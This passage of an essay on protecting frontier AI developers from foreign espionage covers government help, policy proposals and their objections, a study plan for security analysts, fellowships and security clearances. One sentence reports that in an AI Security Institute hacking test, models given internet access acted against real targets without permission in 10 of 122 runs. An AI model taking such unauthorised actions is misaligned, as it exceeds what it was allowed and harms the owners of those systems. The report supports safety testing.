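Suppose a government knows that the rented address in the invented case belongs to a foreign service. It could brief the developer's security chief if she holds a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information. But she might be unable to tell the network engineer why he should block the address, or to warn the colleague the service is trying to recruit. Agencies can reduce this problem with a tear line, a version of a report that leaves out the source so that more people may read it. The engineer would only need to be told to block the address and keep the logs.

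To get clearances, an American company normally needs a government body or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it, usually because of a contract that involves secret work. Thiergart and colleagues list other protections that require official cooperation, including the NSA's strongest certified encryption devices and a government programme for trusted chip manufacturing. They see secret contracts, information-sharing agreements, or a new law as possible ways to get better vetting.

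Companies also give information to governments, as they probably did before the American agencies issued their joint advisory on distillation. The advisory could then help developers that hadn't seen the same traffic themselves and might not have heard about it from a competitor.

### Proposals in Congress and current official work

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that American counterintelligence had fallen behind. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American companies. The White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum research.

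Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, offered the same committee a more detailed plan, calling it a security compact. The government would give frontier developers classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and fast coordination after an incident. In return, the developers would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response.

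For smaller companies, Feith proposes a graduated partnership. Intelligence agencies, working with the FBI and several departments, would look for companies whose technology had become important enough to attract foreign spies. They would first offer a named contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on insiders and foreign investors. Companies would take on stronger duties only if they received classified information or sensitive contracts. This would help founders who receive a suspicious approach and may not know whom to call. Feith leaves open what may be the hardest part, which is how officials would recognise an important start-up before its technology works.

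Other work concerns data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that the sites used to train frontier models form a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. NIST has drafted a guideline that describes the main threats to AI data centres and possible solutions. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Commerce Department work with other departments to map the centres' supply chains and discourage the use of Chinese components. Any company can read guidelines like these without a security clearance, but they don't include warnings that a particular company is currently being watched.

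Britain divides the work among several bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes advice on building AI systems securely. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises companies on espionage, insider threats and building security. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models, needs careful security too, because its tests carry risks. In late July 2026 it deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test, and in 10 of 122 runs they acted against real targets without permission, according to rud.is.

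### Objections to closer ties

Security agencies have aims of their own, and the NSA's record as an adviser is mixed. In the 1970s it worked with IBM on an encryption standard called DES, and outsiders suspected that some unexplained design choices hid a weakness. Around 1990, academics published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that those choices protected DES against it. IBM had known of the method and kept it secret after talks with the NSA. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key.

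A later case went worse. In 2006 NIST standardised a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built in a backdoor, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. A developer can guard against this by asking independent engineers to check any design an agency recommends, but it can't have them check a secret claim about who is planning an attack.

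Close ties could also make a developer less willing to refuse a government. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. An agency that also supplied the company's threat warnings and clearances could have withheld those too. Supporters of cooperation can reply that the company did refuse, and that leaving it open to foreign spies wouldn't make it more independent. Separating security help from government purchasing by law and offering the same warnings to every developer would each reduce the danger.

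The NSA's help may worry foreign customers, such as a German bank that uses an American model. American customers would have the same worry if a Chinese developer worked closely with the Ministry of State Security.

Former officials who advise AI companies can have conflicting interests. In August 2025 Anthropic, which already had a Pentagon contract, announced an advisory council that included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary. The council's stated purpose was to help the United States and allied democracies keep a technological lead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024. Former officials may understand state attackers better than anyone else a company can hire, but they can also help it sell to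 their former colleagues. A company can limit this conflict by publishing its advisers' other jobs and investments, and by keeping those who assess threats out of sales.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check either side. Anthropic has a fair reason for its redactions, since publishing every weakness would help thieves. But it also chooses what to redact, and people inside a company can mistake embarrassing information for dangerous information. Independent reviewers can read the full version and tell the public whether the redacted one is fair. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for giving outside evaluators access to developers' internal systems to assess capabilities and safety measures. The same arrangement could cover weight security. There is some precedent for this. In early 2026, a researcher from METR, an organisation that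 evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new flaws, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

People can also use threat claims to win contracts, funding or restrictions on competitors. Feith opened his testimony with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a frontier model stolen from an American laboratory, and said that Americans had already seen pieces of each scenario he described. The closest publicly known events to a theft of model weights are break-ins at other companies, distillation, and Linwei Ding's theft of documents. Feith cited Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the trial judge threw out in August.

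Feith's proposals may be sound even though he supports them with a vivid story. A point of contact for companies and better warnings would take little money or effort, so they would be worth having even if the danger were much smaller than he fears. More burdensome proposals, such as moving researchers into shielded buildings or banning a competitor's products, need better evidence. When that evidence is secret, members of Congress from both parties and technical experts with clearances could examine it. The public would still have to trust these reviewers, but it would not have to rely only on the agency asking for money or the company asking for protection.

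## How can a security specialist build this expertise?

Few people can yet judge both what a foreign intelligence service might do and what it would find inside an AI developer. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on five neglected AI security problems, such as protecting model weights, and that this work amounted to 40 to 60 full-time jobs. She called her investigation relatively shallow, and most of the people she counted are probably not experts on foreign states.

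People usually come to the subject from one of four backgrounds.

| Background | Usually knows | Usually lacks | Should learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security engineer | How intrusions work and what logs can show | How intelligence services choose targets and recruit people | Cases in which hacking was only part of the operation |
| Intelligence or military professional | How a state plans operations, and how to write a judgement | How developers build models, and who has access | The steps from raw data to a model that customers use |
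| AI researcher | Which ideas are valuable, and for how long | The habit of looking for ways a system could fail | How ordinary break-ins happen |
| Regional or language specialist | Who holds power, and what official texts mean in the original | The technology | What a given number of chips can do |

These are generalisations, and the second row is the least reliable. An "intelligence professional" may have recruited sources, translated intercepted calls or managed budgets. A retired submarine officer may know less about recruitment than an engineer who has investigated two dishonest employees. A person should therefore list the work she has done before choosing what to study.

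### Is AI easier to learn than security?

The career advisers at 80,000 Hours say that people with security skills can learn the relevant AI knowledge much more easily than AI specialists can learn security. They argue that the AI knowledge most of these jobs require is conceptual and can be self-taught, while thinking like an attacker takes long practice. Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, said in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that security is a fairly mature field, so people can learn it elsewhere and then apply it to AI. He added that he was not an expert.

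In August 2025, the AI Security Bootcamp in London taught AI researchers and engineers security fundamentals for four weeks. In April 2026, the same group of teachers ran a bootcamp in Singapore that taught experienced security professionals about AI for seven days. The difference in length fits the advice, but it is weak evidence because the security professionals had preparatory work to do before they arrived, and a course's length also depends on its budget and on how long people can leave their jobs.

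Difficulty hiring security experts is also only weak evidence that their skills are slow to learn. Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2019 that they had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. They explained that talented candidates had many attractive offers, some with seven-figure pay. This shows that security experts were scarce and expensive, but they could have been scarce for reasons other than the time it takes to learn the skills.

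Chaver's list of the people the field most needs includes those with deep experience in AI infrastructure and hardware, which takes longer than a week to gain. The advice is therefore probably right for most security jobs but less reliable for threat assessment. Someone who has to judge how much a stolen training method would help a rival needs to have trained models, or to work closely with someone who has.

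The advice also leaves out a third subject, how states behave. An engineer who has learned how models work may still know little about it.

### A year of study

Five hours of study a week adds up to about 250 hours a year. Each stage below produces something that the next one uses, though nobody has compared this order of study with others.

The student spends the first two months on case files, picking 20 to 25 indictments, government advisories and company incident reports and writing one page on each. Each page records what the attacker wanted, how he first got access, how long he went unnoticed, who noticed him and how, and what the accused person or government replied. It should also separate allegations from established facts. For example, a student who filed Linwei Ding's case under economic espionage after the jury's verdict would have had to move it when the judge threw out those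 convictions.

When reading an advisory, the student marks which sentences describe technical traces and which attribute responsibility, because the evidence for one is often stronger than the evidence for the other. Company reports are worth checking again after a month for corrections.

At least a third of the cases should concern states other than China, and a few should concern Western operations, such as those in the documents Edward Snowden leaked. One or two should be failed prosecutions. Even then, the student can learn from the collection how states operate, but not how often they succeed.

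The student spends months three and four on one state's institutions. Studying one state closely is more useful than studying four superficially, because an analyst must know what is usual to notice what is unusual. For each body that collects foreign technology, the student writes down who runs it, whom it answers to, what work others have attributed to it and when it was last reorganised. She dates every entry because entries go out of date quickly. A student in Shanghai might do the same for the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command.

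Two months is too short a time to learn a language. Someone who relies on machine translation can pay a specialist to check the two or three sentences that a conclusion depends on.

In month five, the student learns how developers train and serve models. The Singapore bootcamp's timetable is a reasonable syllabus. It starts with threat modelling, then covers poisoned data, attacks on language models, isolation of AI chips, protection of weights and physical security of data centres, and ends with ways to control untrustworthy AI systems.

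Practice helps more than reading here. A specialist can rent an AI chip for a few dollars an hour, retrain a small open model on it and put the result behind a simple chat page. She can then list every account, machine, software package and supplier that could have copied or altered the model's weights. Even for a weekend project, the list will be longer than most people expect.

Studying with others is useful at this stage. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish praised a reading group that Anthropic's security chief had run to train security engineers.

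In month six, the student writes a threat assessment of a fictional developer. She might invent a company with 300 staff, rented space in two data centres, a contractor that labels data and one model much better than its competitors'. In no more than five pages, she says what is worth taking, who might want it, how they might get it, how likely that is over the next year and what effect it would have. She also recommends three protective measures and names one existing expense that the company could cut. Choosing a cut is a good test of whether she has compared the risks, because she could recommend extra measures without comparing them.

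In month seven, the student gives the assessment to two critics from different backgrounds. One looks for unsupported numbers and innocent explanations. The other plays the foreign intelligence service, with a fixed budget, and chooses the cheapest way in. If the assessment hardly mentions that route, she revises it. She should keep both the original and the revised version to show future employers how she responds to criticism.

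The student starts forecasting in the first week and continues all year, because many questions take months to resolve. She writes down probabilities for at least 50 events that anyone will be able to check, such as whether a particular government will publicly blame another for a break-in at an AI developer by a certain date. An hour of probability training beforehand is worthwhile. In the remaining months she scores the forecasts, then assesses the same fictional developer again with a different state as the attacker. If she can reuse a paragraph unchanged, it was probably too general the first time.

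### One exercise, from question to score

An engineer at the fictional developer receives an invitation to give a paid talk at a foreign institute nobody in the company knows. Xu Yanjun's approach to the GE Aviation engineer began similarly, but most such invitations are harmless. All the figures in this exercise are invented.

The analyst's manager asks whether the engineer's hosts are spies. The analyst can't score a forecast on that question because the company may never find out. She instead forecasts whether the hosts will ask for unpublished technical information by 30 June if the engineer goes. A request counts if the engineer reports it in writing within a week. The head of security, who doesn't make the forecast, decides whether the information was unpublished.

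The analyst first looks for similar cases. The company's records show 20 earlier invitations from unknown hosts, two of which led to such a request, so she starts with an estimate of 10 percent.

She then considers a detail in the letter. The hosts insist that the engineer bring her work laptop. The analyst guesses that 40 percent of hosts who want secrets would insist on this, compared with 5 percent of ordinary hosts, which makes the detail eight times as likely if the hosts want secrets. In the form of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

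(10 ÷ 90) × 8 ≈ 0.89, or a probability of about 47 percent.

A colleague challenges the 5 percent. Plenty of conference organisers ask speakers to bring their own computers, he says, because the slides work better. The analyst accepts this and raises the figure for ordinary hosts to 10 percent. The detail is now only four times as likely if the hosts want secrets:

(10 ÷ 90) × 4 ≈ 0.44, or about 31 percent.

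She rounds this down and writes: "If the engineer goes, her hosts are unlikely (about 30 percent) to ask for unpublished technical information by 30 June. Confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on 20 earlier cases and a guess about laptops." She adds that she would raise the estimate sharply if the hosts offered to pay for a second, private meeting.

The company can act before it learns whether the forecast was right. It lends the engineer an empty laptop and explains how such approaches usually develop. These precautions cost a few hundred dollars and would have been sensible even if the analyst had put the probability at 10 percent. She chose to forecast a request instead of a loss partly because the empty laptop might have prevented a theft and made a good forecast look wrong.

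In May the hosts ask for her team's training logs, so the Brier score of the forecast is

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

Her first estimate of 47 percent would have scored better, at 0.28, and the starting figure of 10 percent worse, at 0.81, so the colleague's challenge hurt her score. He may still have been right about laptops, since events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. The company can add the case to its records, which now show three requests in 21 invitations, and start asking ordinary conference hosts about laptops so that the next analyst doesn't have to guess.

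### Where to gain experience

Government service offers the closest view of how states operate. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a mid-2026 presidential memorandum that directs the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies with exercises, staff vetting and data centre protection. The memorandum also puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of setting priorities for intelligence on foreign AI. Some of these offices have only a handful of people working on AI, so one newcomer can make a difference. A government programme called Tech Force is recruiting about 1,000 technologists for limited terms, and the government also plans a reserve of vetted outside experts. The drawbacks are lower pay, slow hiring and responsibilities that can move between agencies within months.

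Company security and threat-intelligence teams give faster feedback. An analyst there may see several intrusions a week and learn within days whether her first explanation was right. But she sees only her employer's or its customers' networks, and commercial work can leave little time to work out what a state wants. Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess in 2019 was that newcomers should train in a leading industry team, such as Google's, or in a government agency, such as the NSA or GCHQ, though the people they consulted disagreed. Working inside a frontier developer is the most direct option, but Chaver describes that work as focused on short-term, urgent needs.

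Think tanks such as RAND, IAPS and CSET teach people to write for officials and defend their reasoning in public. Later employers can also judge the work they publish. Salaries can be good. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) advertised a fixed-term post at $110,900 to $183,300 a year. But a think-tank analyst may write about state hackers for years without investigating an intrusion, and often never learns whether her judgements were right.

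Evaluation institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI, are the best places to learn what models can do for an attacker, but they teach less about recruitment or strategy. An engineer with no background in national security would probably gain most from two or three years in threat intelligence, followed by a period in government or a think tank. An intelligence officer might do better to go straight to an evaluation institute or a developer.

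### Fellowships and courses in late 2026

Fellowships let people try a new kind of work without committing to it permanently. The Horizon Fellowship pays for one or two years of full-time policy work in the US government, Congress or a think tank, according to a Rutgers careers notice. Grantable's listing, *Horizon Fellowship*, gives the pay. RAND's fellowship, described in *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, is for research. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, Cambridge ERA:AI and MATS offer shorter, supervised research placements. The University of Warwick's *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* admits intelligence researchers as well as academics and engineers, but charges a fee.

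| Programme | Length | Who it is for | Money | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, Washington | 1 to 2 years | Experts in AI and other new technologies, including recent graduates | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for juniors (2026 rates) | Applications closed 30 August 2026 |
| RAND fellowship, US or Britain | Usually 6 months, renewable up to 3 years | People able to obtain a US or British clearance | $40,000 to $200,000 in the US | Advertised in early 2026 |
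| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | People with the right to work in the US | $21,000 stipend | 18 January to 9 April 2027 |
| Cambridge ERA:AI | 10 weeks | Aspiring researchers | Paid | 18 January to 26 March 2027 |
| MATS, Berkeley and London | 10 weeks | Researchers in AI alignment, security and governance | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | 28 September to 4 December 2026 |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | 7 days | Experienced security professionals | Free, with accommodation | 20 to 26 April 2026 |
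| University of Warwick | 8 weeks | Academics, engineers and officials | Participants pay £3,000 | 2026 |

Many application deadlines fall between June and mid-September. In 2026 they were 7 June for MATS, 12 July for GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, 30 August for Horizon and 13 September for Cambridge ERA:AI. A student who starts the year of study in January would have a finished threat assessment to send with her applications.

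Some programmes suit particular backgrounds. CNAS's *Now Accepting Applications for the 2027 Class* (2026) invites national security professionals aged 27 to 35 to apply for a year-long, part-time fellowship with 20 to 25 places. The fellowship would help someone already in government more than an engineer. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes an online course that requires no minimum experience or move to Washington. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* offers a free course of two to six weeks for people with no security background, though it was only collecting expressions of interest in future sessions.

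Applicants should check that a programme still exists before planning around it. TechCongress's AI Security Fellowship placed people in agencies to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the fellowship has closed to applicants. The Heron AI Security Fellowship offers experienced security professionals four months of mostly remote research. It had a deadline in December 2025, and it isn't clear when it will next run.

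### What a clearance gives and costs

A security clearance can give an analyst access to a government's secret warnings and the reports behind them, but only to those her job requires.

*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that an applicant for an American security clearance must be a US citizen, and that a government agency must sponsor her for a post that needs classified access. She normally receives a conditional job offer first. Investigators then look into her finances, drug use, foreign contacts and conduct, and officials weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. If she later moves to a job without classified access, the clearance may become inactive, although her eligibility lasts for a set period.

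Getting a security clearance is slow. A Secret clearance takes three to six months on average and a Top Secret clearance six to 12, according to the Washington Center, which arranges internships. Top Secret access to the most sensitive intelligence, with a polygraph test, takes 12 to 18 months or more. The University of Kansas's *Intelligence Community Tips for the Hiring & Security Clearance Process* puts the average wait between a conditional offer from an intelligence agency and the first day of work at nine to 15 months. An applicant therefore has good reason to keep her current job after receiving a conditional offer.

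Some common fears about getting a security clearance are unfounded. Walsh and colleagues explain that there is no blacklist of countries, that dual citizens don't have to give up their other nationality, and that seeking mental health treatment doesn't hurt an application. Hiding a problem often does more damage than the problem itself would. However, current marijuana use is generally incompatible with a clearance, even in states that allow it.

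Other burdens last as long as the job or longer. Cleared staff have to report certain foreign contacts and usually need approval for private trips abroad, and the government keeps checking their records. Many must also submit their writing for official review before publication, a duty that lasts for life for former CIA officers. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former officer's earnings from a book he hadn't submitted, even though the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained secrets. Someone who wants to publish on state threats should read the secrecy agreement carefully before signing it.

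ClearanceJobs' *Avoid This Self Inflicted Wound on Your SF 86* (2023) warns that merely applying for a clearance makes a person a target for foreign intelligence services. Ladish recalls the theft of some 22 million US government personnel records, many of them from background checks and containing information that could help a blackmailer. He attributes the theft to Chinese state hackers, but the Chinese government has denied responsibility.

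### Learning without a clearance, or outside the United States

The whole year of study uses public material, so it doesn't require a clearance. Public sources can teach a specialist how intelligence services have operated, how a state organises its research and how developers build models, but not which companies a service is targeting this month or whether an official's claim about a secret source is true. Because the AI industry changes so fast, a well-read outsider may still judge the value of a stolen technique better than an official with access to the secret file.

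Many useful jobs don't require a clearance. Horizon notes that some work at CAISI, the Energy Department and the Treasury is unclassified, while the NSA and other intelligence agencies generally require full clearances. Private threat-intelligence firms employ people in many countries.

Someone who isn't a US citizen can usually start in her own country, where she may qualify for a clearance that no American agency could give her. In Britain, RUSI's *Cyber Effects Fellowship* offers workshops, eight online seminars and advice from experts on state cyber operations. MATS promises immigration support for its Berkeley office in its European mailing-list notice, and it also has a site in London. Horizon can't sponsor visas for its online course and generally expects applicants to have permission to work in the United States already. OpenAI's research fellowship allows remote participation, according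 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, but fellows get no access to the company's internal systems, so it would teach them little about how a developer protects its model weights.

Anyone who studies intelligence services should also check the law where they live. China's counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, covers documents related to national security even if they are not classified. The Chinese government says the law does not threaten lawful business and research, but a student in China who collects procurement notices would be wise to get legal advice.

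### How to recognise an expert

Employers who need this expertise often can't judge it. Zabel and Muehlhauser admitted that their limited knowledge of the security field made it harder to attract and evaluate candidates. Employers in that position may be tempted to rely on a candidate's former title, such as deputy director of an intelligence agency.

A job title shows what an organisation once trusted someone to do. It may reflect skill at managing people or budgets, knowledge of a different region, or methods that were current ten years ago. A clearance shows only that a government was willing to trust the person with secrets. A candidate can't describe her best secret work, and the interviewer may be impressed simply because it is secret. She may also have business interests she should disclose.

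A sample of work is better evidence. Ogar (2025) reports that Horizon marks application materials without seeing applicants' names and pays applicants for the time they spend on tests. The Singapore bootcamp set a short exercise before a 30-minute interview. On its *Heron AI Security Fellowship* application form, Apart Research asks for a sample from the applicant's main field.

A developer could give each candidate the same four-page file on an invented incident, with three hours to write a one-page assessment. The file should contain one irrelevant but alarming detail, such as a foreign-sounding name, and a dull explanation that fits most of the facts. The graders, who don't know who wrote what, check whether the candidate

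- keeps what the file reports apart from what she infers;
- considers the dull explanation and gives it a probability;
- says what new evidence would change her mind;
- recommends something the company could do on Monday.

In the interview afterwards, interviewers can ask the candidate how her answer would change if the suspicious address were in an allied country. A good answer might be that the probability falls somewhat, because allies have other ways to get information. Saying there would be nothing to worry about is a bad answer. An employer without its own specialists can pay two outsiders from different backgrounds to grade the test papers separately, then look closely at any on which the graders disagree.

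A record of scored forecasts is harder to fake than a good interview, provided somebody else kept the record and it includes the failures. It also has to be long enough. Suppose a candidate gave each of ten unrelated events a 70 percent chance, and those probabilities were exactly right. Between five and nine of the events would usually happen, so a result of five or nine would be weak evidence about her skill. With 100 such forecasts, between 61 and 79 events would usually happen, and a result of 50 would be a clear sign of overconfidence. Few candidates have a record that long, and many former officials have none they can show.

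An employer can also ask a candidate about a judgement she got wrong and what she did differently afterwards. If her own cases are secret, she can discuss a judgement she made about public events. Former colleagues can often say what kind of work she did, and whether she changed her mind when the evidence changed, without revealing any secrets. The employer can also ask her a question from outside her field to find out whether she will admit that she doesn't know the answer. Someone who spent 20 years studying Russian submarines may have no idea how a Chinese provincial security bureau recruits engineers.
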